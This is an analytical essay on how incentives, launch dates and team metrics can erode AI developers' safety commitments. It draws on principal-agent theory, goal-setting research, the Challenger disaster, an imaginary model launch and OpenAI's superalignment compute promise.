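# How pay, launch dates and team metrics weaken safety commitments inside AI developers

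## Safety commitments and the people who carry them out

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test its models, what resources it will give to safety work, how it will protect its systems from theft, or under what conditions it will release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors have made many of these promises since 2023. They made some to governments, put some in published policies, and made a few in press announcements.

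Individual employees carry out a company's safety commitments, mostly through small choices such as how many days to spend on a test, whether to rerun an odd result, or whether to ask for a later launch. These are local decisions, meaning choices that belong to one person or team and on which a company-wide commitment partly depends. The salaries, company shares, performance reviews and promotions of the people who make them often depend on something other than safety. People disagree about how much this weakens the commitments.

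### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first well-known set of pledges, which the Biden administration announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies promised, among other things, to test the security of their systems before release, with outsiders taking part.

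At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they test their models for severe risks and what they do about those risks. Four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of the twenty as having published a policy by December 2025. The pledge included no penalty for companies that did not publish one.

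The latest promise of this kind is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The accord's title refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text. Each company promises to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It must empower an internal team to check that those controls work, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to do the same. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

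The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the steps.

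Trump gave reporters a reason to expect compliance with the accord, saying, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). OpenAI or Anthropic could lose a great deal in an accident. But the argument is weaker for an engineer who decides not to rerun a test, because that engineer would bear very little of the loss.

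In early December the signatories agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The commitment on the board committee is softer. Companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The person responsible for hiring the auditor at each company therefore had about four weeks, and could meet the deadline equally well by choosing the most thorough firm or the one that could sign soonest.

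The signing also exposed the underlying disagreement about whether innovation conflicts with safety. Duball reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If Huang is right, the people who carry out the promises rarely have to choose between them. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center on the internet and society, complained to reporters of "race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making".

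### Frameworks, resources and the law

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" means the most capable current models. Most frameworks set thresholds. The developer describes a level of ability that would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests whether a model has reached it. If it has, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company does not release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

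Some of the twelve safety frameworks in METR's comparison are loosely worded, so someone has to decide what counts as sufficient. Amazon's developers will apply "appropriate safeguards", and xAI describes metrics that it "may utilize". Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. There is a reasonable case for vague wording. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on the ground that understanding of the risks is still at an early stage, and a precise number chosen too early could well be wrong. But vague wording also makes a commitment depend more on the judgment of whoever applies it.

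Promises of resources can leave timing and allocation unsettled even when they include figures, which make them look firmer. In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The statement did not specify how much of the 20% should arrive in any given month, or which employee would allocate it when a product team wanted the same machines.

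Of these promises, only the frameworks have become a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer still writes most of the content. If a company has promised "appropriate safeguards", the law now requires it to apply them, but this changes little for the person who decides which safeguards are appropriate.

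In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers. The 2023 pledges, the Seoul pledges and the accord remain voluntary. Promises of resources are also voluntary unless a company copies them into its framework. The accord allows for later legislation, but Duball describes Congress as at an impasse.

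### One model from training to release

An imaginary developer has a new model called Heron. Under the company's framework, which resembles real ones, staff must test for dangerous capabilities before release, and the company will not release a model above the threshold until safeguards have sufficiently minimized the risk.

In January, the head of product sets the launch date for 14 April, because the company's conference for software developers opens that day and a competitor will probably launch something in May. The chief executive agrees, and the sales team tells large customers. No safety rule covers these decisions. The plan leaves six weeks after the main training run: two for post-training (further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant), three for safety tests and one for review.

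Post-training overruns by ten days because the training lead has found a fault in how Heron handles long documents and wants to fix it. Nobody moves the conference, so testing loses ten days and has eleven left. The framework requires testing before release but sets no minimum length for the tests.

An evaluation lead runs the tests. A model can fail a dangerous task because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tries, so good testing includes elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Only seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison commit to it. Suppose the model Heron reaches its threshold if it solves half of a set of hard hacking tasks. A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, and Heron has a 15% chance on each attempt. With ten attempts per task, it will solve about 80% of the tasks on average (1 − 0.85¹⁰). But the evaluation lead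 has time for only three, with which it will solve about 39% (1 − 0.85³). Heron therefore lands below a threshold it would have easily passed with ten attempts, and the team can still truthfully tell management that it ran the required test.

The team could also save time in less noticeable ways, such as testing a snapshot of Heron from a week earlier and assuming that the finished version behaves the same way, which may be true.

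People outside the companies are also involved. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that government officials and the main developers met at the White House in August 2026 to discuss rules for frontier models. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a scheme under which companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. If that description is accurate, submitting a model five days before launch fits the scheme as well as submitting it 30 days before.

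Outside testers also depend on an employee to answer their questions, and that employee must decide how freely to answer, which carries its own risks. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary from whistleblower advocates, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after the accord, including one who had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, which they dispute.

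An advisory group reads the results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one such body, and among other things it reviews and approves the company's descriptions of how severe harm could occur. At Heron's developer, the group can recommend a delay but not impose one. Its members receive a forty-page summary on Thursday and meet on Monday. The chair asks about the three attempts per task. The evaluation lead answers, correctly, that the team used the same number for the previous model, and the group moves on.

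Before release, a model must pass a check called the launch gate, where the chief executive decides whether to approve it. The safeguards team reports that Heron's filter stops most dangerous requests and that a better filter will be ready in May. The chief executive judges the current filter sufficient for now, and the model launches on 14 April. In June a product manager has an improved version of Heron and describes it as an update, which exempts it from the full tests because the framework requires them only for new models.

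### How developers pay and judge their staff

The people who carry out an AI developer's safety commitments all have employment contracts, and most have a manager. The details differ between developers, but the basic terms are common across Californian technology companies.

Salary is the steady part of pay. A bonus is an additional cash payment, usually yearly, that depends on the company's results, the employee's rating or both. Equity is pay in company shares or rights to them, and its value rises and falls with the company's. Employees usually come to own equity gradually, on a schedule called vesting. A common schedule runs for four years, and employees who leave forfeit whatever has not vested. Suppose the evaluation lead joined with a grant worth $800,000. After a year she owns a quarter of it. If the company's value per share has doubled by then, the remaining three quarters have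 risen from $600,000 to $1.2 million, and she loses them if she resigns or the company dismisses her.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they don't trade on a stock exchange. Staff have to wait for the company to arrange a sale to investors or list its stock. Anthropic filed for a listing in October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for some existing shareholders to sell alongside the company, but leaves the price and number of shares blank. Anthropic will also issue its employees, apart from the co-founders, a special class of share that votes on a few matters and has no economic rights. In the months before an arranged sale or a listing, staff who plan to sell have more reason than usual to care what investors think of the company, and a delayed launch could plausibly matter to investors.

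Equity also gives employees a reason to care about safety, since a serious accident would reduce the value of their shares. But one evaluation lead's choice between three attempts and ten will almost never affect the share price, and her manager's opinion of her is a more immediate concern.

That opinion becomes formal in a performance review, in which a manager rates an employee's work over the past six or twelve months, often with comments from colleagues. The rating affects the employee's bonus, further equity grants and promotion, which brings a higher salary and more authority. Managers often rely on a team metric, a number they use to judge a team's success. The head of product's metric might be Heron's daily users, and the training lead's might be a score on a coding benchmark. The evaluation lead's might be the share of tests her team finishes on schedule, and with three attempts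 per task, the team finishes all of them on schedule.

She would probably have preferred ten, but she had eleven days, a method the advisory group had accepted before, and colleagues who had told customers to expect Heron in April. The chief executive meant what the framework said when he signed it. When can an organization's sincere promise fail through choices that each look reasonable to the person making them?

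## Why people neglect safety work when other work is rewarded

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, Kerr (1995) observes that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. A university may hope for good teaching but promote its professors for publications, and lectures can then get worse even if nobody there is against teaching. Heron's developer likewise hopes for thorough tests but judges its evaluation lead on whether the tests finish on schedule.

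Rewards include more than pay. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) argues that accounting scholars who followed Kerr narrowed his "reward system" to incentive pay and stopped looking at the other ways companies influence behavior. A developer that pays no bonus for launches can still promote the people who launch products, praise them in front of their colleagues and give them the most interesting projects. A director who looks only at the bonus plan could easily miss these other rewards.

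It's easy to see why people do little unrewarded work, but Kerr's observation doesn't explain why safety work would suffer when a company rewards it and then raises the reward for something else.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why people neglect some tasks when others are rewarded. Economists use principal-agent models to study how an employer (the principal) should pay an employee (the agent) whose effort the employer can't observe directly. Earlier models mostly gave the employee a single task and implied that companies should use far more performance pay than they actually do. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the employee several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

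People with several duties tend to neglect those that are poorly measured or rewarded, which is known as the multitask problem. For example, critics of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

A small version of the model shows how it works. An engineer puts effort e₁ into shipping a product and effort e₂ into safety. Each unit of shipping effort brings her a reward of b₁, and each unit of safety effort brings b₂. The rewards can include money, her manager's good opinion and her own satisfaction, all converted to one scale. Her effort also has a cost to her, in fatigue and lost evenings:

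cost = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 + k·e₁·e₂

The squared terms make each additional unit of work on a task more tiring than the one before. When k is positive, the last term makes work on one task more tiring the more a person works on the other, as happens when both use the same hours and concentration.

The engineer chooses the efforts that make b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ minus the cost as large as possible. At that point, one more unit of either kind of work would cost her exactly what it brings in:

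b₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

b₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

The second equation gives e₂ = b₂ − k·e₁. Putting this into the first and collecting terms gives her shipping effort, and the same steps the other way round give her safety effort:

e₁ = (b₁ − k·b₂)/(1 − k²)

e₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁)/(1 − k²)

These hold as long as k lies between −1 and 1 and neither effort comes out negative. The reward for shipping, b₁, appears in the formula for safety effort with a minus sign. Here is what happens with k = 0.5 when the company raises the shipping reward and leaves the safety reward alone:

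| Shipping reward (b₁) | Safety reward (b₂) | Shipping effort | Safety effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

Raising b₁, the reward for the engineer's other work, from 0.4 to 0.7 cuts her safety effort by three quarters, and raising it to 0.8 cuts her safety effort to zero. Her total effort rises, so her manager sees her working harder than before. The company could truthfully tell its board that it had not reduced its rewards for safety work.

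The company could bring safety effort back to 0.27 by raising the safety reward as well. With b₁ at 0.7, it would have to raise b₂ from 0.4 to 0.55. But this only works if the company can tell how much safety work the engineer has done.

These results depend on k. If k is zero, safety effort stays at 0.4 whatever the company pays for shipping. If k is negative, doing one kind of work makes the other easier, perhaps because tools that engineers build to ship faster also speed up safety tests. With k = −0.5, the same increase in the shipping reward raises safety effort from 0.8 to 1.0. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the signing of the White House accord that innovation and safety don't conflict, he was in effect claiming that k is zero or below. That may be true of a whole company over several years, but it is less plausible for an evaluation lead with eleven days left.

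### Why weak incentives can be best

If nobody can measure safety effort, the company can't pay for it, so b₂ consists only of the engineer's own motivation, such as conscience or professional pride. The company can then influence her safety work only by changing what it pays for shipping.

How much should it pay? Write V₁ for what one more unit of shipping effort is worth to the company and V₂ for what one more unit of safety effort is worth. Applied to the cost function above, and leaving aside a correction for employees who dislike uncertain pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives

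best b₁ = V₁ − k·V₂

With k = 0.5 and the two kinds of work equally valuable, the company should set the shipping reward at half of what shipping effort is worth to it. If safety effort is worth twice as much as shipping effort, the company should offer no shipping reward and pay only a salary, even if it can measure shipping perfectly.

The effect is most extreme when k = 1. Splitting effort between the tasks is then no easier than putting it all into one, so the engineer works only on whichever task pays more. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee then works better than any bonus for punctuality, because even a small bonus would lead the builder to put all their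 effort into speed.

This could explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial construction is more standardized, so the buyer can specify and check quality separately. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that the difference could also arise because homeowners keep changing the design, which would void a clause about timing. An AI developer that rewards its staff for meeting a launch date is probably closer to the homeowner, because anyone can see whether Heron launched on 14 April, but it takes an expert to judge whether three attempts per task were enough.

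The case for weak incentives assumes that people will do some work without being rewarded for it. In the homeowner model, a builder enjoys work up to a point, so he still does a fair amount of it on a fixed fee. Up to that point he also doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he is willing to follow the homeowner's preference. If safety staff at an AI developer are like this, a flat salary and a clear request could get good results. If they do only what brings a reward, the same salary would produce very little work of any kind, including safety work.

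The model also assumes that the employer values safety and knows roughly how much. A chief executive who values it too little will reward shipping too strongly, and no formula for the best bonus will correct this. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that their model is best suited to pay over a short period, such as a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. It therefore describes bonuses and performance reviews better than equity that vests over four years.

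The real-world evidence for the model comes from ordinary business. Franchisees of fast-food chains such as McDonald's kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive at all. The model predicts this difference because a manager with a strong sales bonus might neglect a restaurant that belongs to someone else. The evidence is suggestive, and it comes from an industry very different from software.

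Companies can also change the jobs instead of the pay. In the model, the best arrangement gives one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak ones. A separate safety team on flat pay fits this arrangement. But splitting the jobs only stops the two kinds of work from competing for one person's effort. Heron's testers lost ten days because the training lead needed the time, and they would have lost those days under any pay scheme.

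### False reports near a missed goal

In the multitask model, people may neglect some tasks but never lie, though real people sometimes do. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether goals encourage false reports. The researchers gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds of a word puzzle, in which each student made as many English words as possible from seven letters. They told one group to do its best. They gave a second group the goal of nine words per round, which only about a tenth of people in a pilot study had reached. Students in a third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

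The students then had plenty of time to check their own work with a dictionary. For each round, they ticked a box to say whether they had made at least nine valid words. The experimenters left the room. Students put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, and those in the third group paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. The students didn't know that one extra round had used a different set of letters for each of them, which let the researchers match every answer sheet to its workbook without learning anyone's name.

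In the do-your-best group, 10.5% of students overstated their results at least once, compared with 22.7% of students with only a goal and 30.2% of those with a goal and money. Careless students would have understated their results about as often as they overstated them. Students in the two groups with goals understated theirs much less often, so carelessness doesn't explain the pattern.

False claims were most common when a student had just missed the nine-word goal. In rounds with exactly eight valid words, students claimed nine or more 15% of the time in the do-your-best group, 34% with a goal, and 48% with a goal and money. These percentages are based on about thirty rounds per group, and one student could contribute several rounds.

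A goal may tempt people to misreport even without money attached, since the difference between the two groups with goals was not statistically significant. The evidence for this is thin, because the comparison between a goal without money and no goal only just passed a one-sided test (p = 0.048), and a two-sided test would have given a p-value near 0.10. The evidence for the effect of a goal with money is much stronger.

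All but one of the students who took unearned money first ticked a box falsely claiming they had earned it. The other student took one dollar. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the false report made taking the money easier to justify. This small finding is relevant to anyone who relies on internal records.

Most students were honest, even with money at stake and no visible chance of detection. The researchers say goals may not increase cheating much where others can see the work and hold people accountable for it. How well the result applies to an AI developer therefore depends on who rechecks the work. If an evaluation lead's model solves 51% of a set of dangerous tasks and the threshold is 50%, she could bring the score below the threshold by deciding that one borderline solution doesn't count. She might even be right. The temptation to apply the safety standard less strictly is greatest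 in such close cases, and a colleague who reads only the final percentage will not notice the decision.

Later research has looked for motives other than reward. *Motivated to disengage* argues that expected rewards only partly explain this behavior, and it examines people's commitment to the goal and their moral disengagement, which means persuading themselves that their usual standards don't apply. The word-puzzle experiment gives mixed support at best for the role of commitment, since students who overstated their results had been no more committed to the goal beforehand than those who hadn't. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* proposes that a run of demanding goals wears down self-control. If that is right, staff at a company that releases a new model every few months would be more likely to neglect safety work at the third deadline than at the first.

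### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

Five years after the experiment, two of the researchers who ran it joined two other scholars in criticizing targets much more broadly. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argued that managers use goals too freely and that researchers had largely ignored the harm. It compared goal setting to a prescription drug that needs careful dosing and a warning label.

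Much of *Goals Gone Wild* describes corporate disasters. In the early 1990s, Sears set its auto repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. The Ford Pinto is the case closest to an AI launch. Ford wanted a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000" on sale for 1970, but set no explicit goal for safety. According to the article, managers at many levels signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, including one on the fuel tank, which could catch fire in a collision.

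In one experiment the article also cites, students proofread a paragraph that contained errors of both grammar and content. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those given an explicit goal for one kind. In another, people choosing stocks had goals for both quantity and quality, and when both goals were hard, they sacrificed quality. This second result suggests that developers may not solve the problem by adding a safety goal to every team's other goals, because teams may still favor the goal that is easier to count.

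Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had built much of the theory of goal setting, responded angrily. In *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009), they accused the critics of relying on anecdotes, and CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* quotes them calling the critics "reporters with an axe to grind". They asked of the word-puzzle experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They had a serious point, because hundreds of studies had found that specific, difficult goals improve performance, while only a few had found harm. They also said that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers.

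In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that anecdotes prove nothing about causes, but argued that they can still show where to look. They added that most experiments on goals give participants no opportunity to cheat or to neglect anything the researchers care about, so these experiments can't find such harms however common they are. Latham and Locke responded again in their paper *Science and Ethics* (2009), published in the same issue of the journal.

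Locke and Latham are right that the disasters are a poor guide to how often goals do harm. People rarely write case studies about companies whose targets worked without trouble, and Sears and Ford surely had problems besides their targets. But the critics' explanation for the lack of contrary evidence is convincing, and neither side could say how common serious harm is.

The dispute over goal-setting may matter less for safety commitments than it seems. Both sides accept that a specific, difficult goal draws effort towards itself, and Locke and Latham's own research is the best evidence for this. If a team has a launch date, a target for daily users and a safety duty to test "appropriately", the first two goals draw effort away from testing because they are effective.

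### How a warning sign becomes normal

People also neglect dangers they sincerely believe are under control, so incentives don't explain every case. The best-known study of this is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of the booster rockets and let hot gas escape.

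The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned that cold would stop the O-ring seals from working properly. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. NASA had also known for years that O-rings were coming back damaged. A presidential commission blamed "flawed decision making", and its report gave the impression that managers had knowingly taken a chance and broken rules to stay on schedule.

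The sociologist Diane Vaughan began from the same assumption. She was looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and Challenger seemed ideal. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) writes that in the thirteenth month of her research she compared the three most controversial rule violations the commission had identified with NASA's own procedures. She found that all three actions had followed the rules, so she discarded her hypothesis and started over.

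She then reconstructed NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, drawing on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. The interviews took place after the accident, when people had good reason to defend themselves, but many of the documents predate it and so could not have been written to excuse it.

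Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of rule-breaking as normal because earlier breaches did no visible harm. At NASA the "rule" was the expectation that hot gas should not damage the O-ring seals at all. Engineers couldn't observe the seals during a flight. When a shuttle came back with a damaged seal, they worked out what had happened and fixed it, for example with heat-resistant putty. Shuttles kept coming back, and after enough flights NASA regarded some damage as an acceptable risk. People then compared new damage with earlier damage instead of with the original expectation.

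By January 1986 this had also shifted the burden of proof to the engineers who objected to the launch. They needed data showing that the cold made it unsafe, and according to Columbia Magazine they didn't have enough to persuade the managers.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle program completed 24 flights before losing Challenger on the 25th. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96²⁴). NASA could easily have had the same record while running a risk that nobody would have approved in advance.

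Something similar happened in Heron's review, where the advisory group accepted three attempts per task because the team had used three before. The previous model had caused no visible harm, but that is almost no evidence about whether three attempts are enough to reveal a dangerous ability. If the next team has even less time and makes two attempts, it will compare two with three rather than with ten.

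Accounts of Vaughan's work differ in how much they emphasize pressure to launch. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book published on PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, presents her main causes as additions to schedule pressure, while Columbia Magazine includes production pressure among the causes of normalization itself. Either way, her findings imply a limit to what a change in pay could have achieved. Stronger penalties might have stopped managers who knew they were gambling, but managers who believed the seals were safe enough might well have approved the same launch even with no stake in the schedule.

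NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of foam insulation struck its wing during launch. The investigating board's findings were similar to those on Challenger. The board had asked Vaughan to join it, so its findings aren't fully independent support for her theory, but they suggest that learning about the problem once was not enough to fix it.

### When everyone expects someone else to object

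Several people could have stopped Heron's launch or at least complained about the testing. Large organizations often divide responsibility this way, partly to catch mistakes, but doing so has two drawbacks.

One reason is that nobody sees the whole problem. According to PSNet's summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a main cause of the accident was that knowledge was scattered among closed-off groups, and secrecy within the groups made this worse. The book has a chapter titled "Structural Secrecy". At Heron's developer, the evaluation lead knew that three attempts were too few for comfort, and the safeguards team knew that a better filter was a month away. Either fact alone might be tolerable, but someone who knew both would have had a much stronger reason to ask for a delay.

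The other drawback remains even when every reviewer sees the flaw. Suppose one objection is enough to get a bad test repeated, but whoever objects has to put up with an awkward meeting and some annoyed colleagues. Suppose also that each reviewer would mind an uncorrected flaw five times as much as objecting. A reviewer on her own will speak up, but if there are several, each may stay silent in the hope that another will object.

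Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If all the reviewers behave alike and can't coordinate, then in equilibrium each is indifferent between objecting and keeping quiet, which requires a one-in-five chance that all the *others* keep quiet. With two reviewers, each therefore keeps quiet 20% of the time, and both do so 4% of the time. With five, each keeps quiet about 67% of the time (0.67⁴ ≈ 0.2), and the chance that nobody objects rises to about 13%.

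More checks can still help, because real reviewers can talk to each other and a fifth may notice something the other four missed. But the calculation explains how a flaw can get past several conscientious people. Heron's evaluation lead could assume that the advisory group would demand more attempts if it thought three were too few. The group could assume that she would have asked for more time if she needed it, and the chief executive saw that neither had objected.

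Holmstrom and Milgrom find, from incentive theory alone, that an employer should make just one person responsible for each task. Under the White House accord, the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee can each reasonably expect the others to report a problem, unless the company has named one person who must say whether a given test was good enough.

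## Tracing a commitment to the person who decides

An assessor can look for the person responsible for keeping a promise before anything goes wrong. The assessor starts from the promise's exact wording and lists the decisions it depends on. For each decision, the assessor asks who makes it, what the company rewards that person for, who can object, what record the company keeps, and what would count as a breach.

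For a promise to test models before release, for example, one question is how many days the testers get. It's best to write down what would count as a breach before looking at the evidence, because it's easy to decide afterwards that a shortfall was within the rules. Often nobody at the company can answer one of the questions, and the promise is usually weakest at that point.

OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research is a good case to practice on because the wording is public and reporters later learned a fair amount about who refused what.

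### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team to work on controlling superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement and were to lead the team. The 20% was a share of "the compute we've secured to date". Compute means computing power, which in practice is mostly time on specialized chips.

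The announcement is inconsistent about who would get the 20%. In the summary at the top, it goes to "this effort", directly after a mention of the new team, so someone who read only the summary would think the chips belonged to the Superalignment team. Further down, it goes to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over four years, and OpenAI expects "many teams to contribute", so a reader might conclude that the team had to share the chips.

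The timing was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years. The promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. People also forgot that the promise covered only computing power "secured to date". When five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to the company a year later, they asked about 20% "of its computing resources", an amount that would grow as OpenAI bought more chips.

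These readings imply very different amounts of compute. Each unit in the table is 1% of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, running for one year.

| Reading of the promise | Units due in the first year | Units due over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20 | 80 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 |
| 20% of all OpenAI's chips, if their number doubles every year | 20 | 300 |

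The amount due in the first year varies twentyfold between versions of the commitment. The four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the version in the third row, even though it dissolved the team in 2024.

### One refusal at a time

Kahn relied on about half a dozen people who knew the Superalignment team's work. All spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

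According to these sources, the team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and its share never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for additional "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn. The team did publish some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

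The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, which left the team without the only member who had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's absence explains less than the others thought.

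Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a New Yorker article on Sam Altman, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to a summary by Tech Brew, the article reported that the team actually got around 1–2% of the computing power, on the oldest hardware.

Like the promise, this estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which total the percentage refers to. Suppose OpenAI had three times as many chips in 2024 as in July 2023. A team that used 2% of them for a year would have received the equivalent of 6% of the July 2023 total, which is enough to satisfy the reading of 5% a year. But on either reading that gives the team 20% from the start, it would have received less than a third of what it was due.

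### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's replies

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever announced his departure. In a public statement quoted by CNN (2024), Leike said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Because Leike spoke on the record, his statement is stronger evidence of a compute shortage than the anonymous accounts, but he gave no figures and did not accuse the company of breaking the 20% promise.

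Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that "we have a lot more to do". In a joint post, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "harmony of safety and capabilities" and, according to Kahn, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25, that it was moving them to other research groups. A spokesperson told CNN that the move would help the company meet its superalignment objectives.

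The senators then asked whether OpenAI planned to honor the 20% commitment and, "if not", what percentage of its computing resources it was giving to safety research. NDTV (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise. Because he said yes, he didn't have to give the actual percentage. The senators should have asked for the figure either way.

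Altman added in a post that "as we said last july", OpenAI would allocate at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company". He had a point about the scope, since the 2023 announcement did mention many teams, but he also widened the purpose. The announcement was about controlling superintelligence, and it described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. If that work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep the promise without giving any additional chips to controlling superintelligence.

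### The decisions behind the 20%

Here is the result of tracing the promise, as far as an outsider can do it. The names come from Kahn's anonymous sources.

| Decision | Who makes it | Rewarded for | Who can object | Record | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to spread the 20% over four years | Nobody named | – | Team leaders | None known | Under 20% by July 2027, at the latest |
| The team's quarterly budget | OpenAI's leaders | Not public | Sutskever, until November 2023 | Internal budget | Undefined |
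| Each flex request | McGrew, Murati and others | Not public | No appeal known | Not public | Undefined |
| Which work counts | Nobody named | – | Anyone who reads the announcement | The announcement | Undefined |

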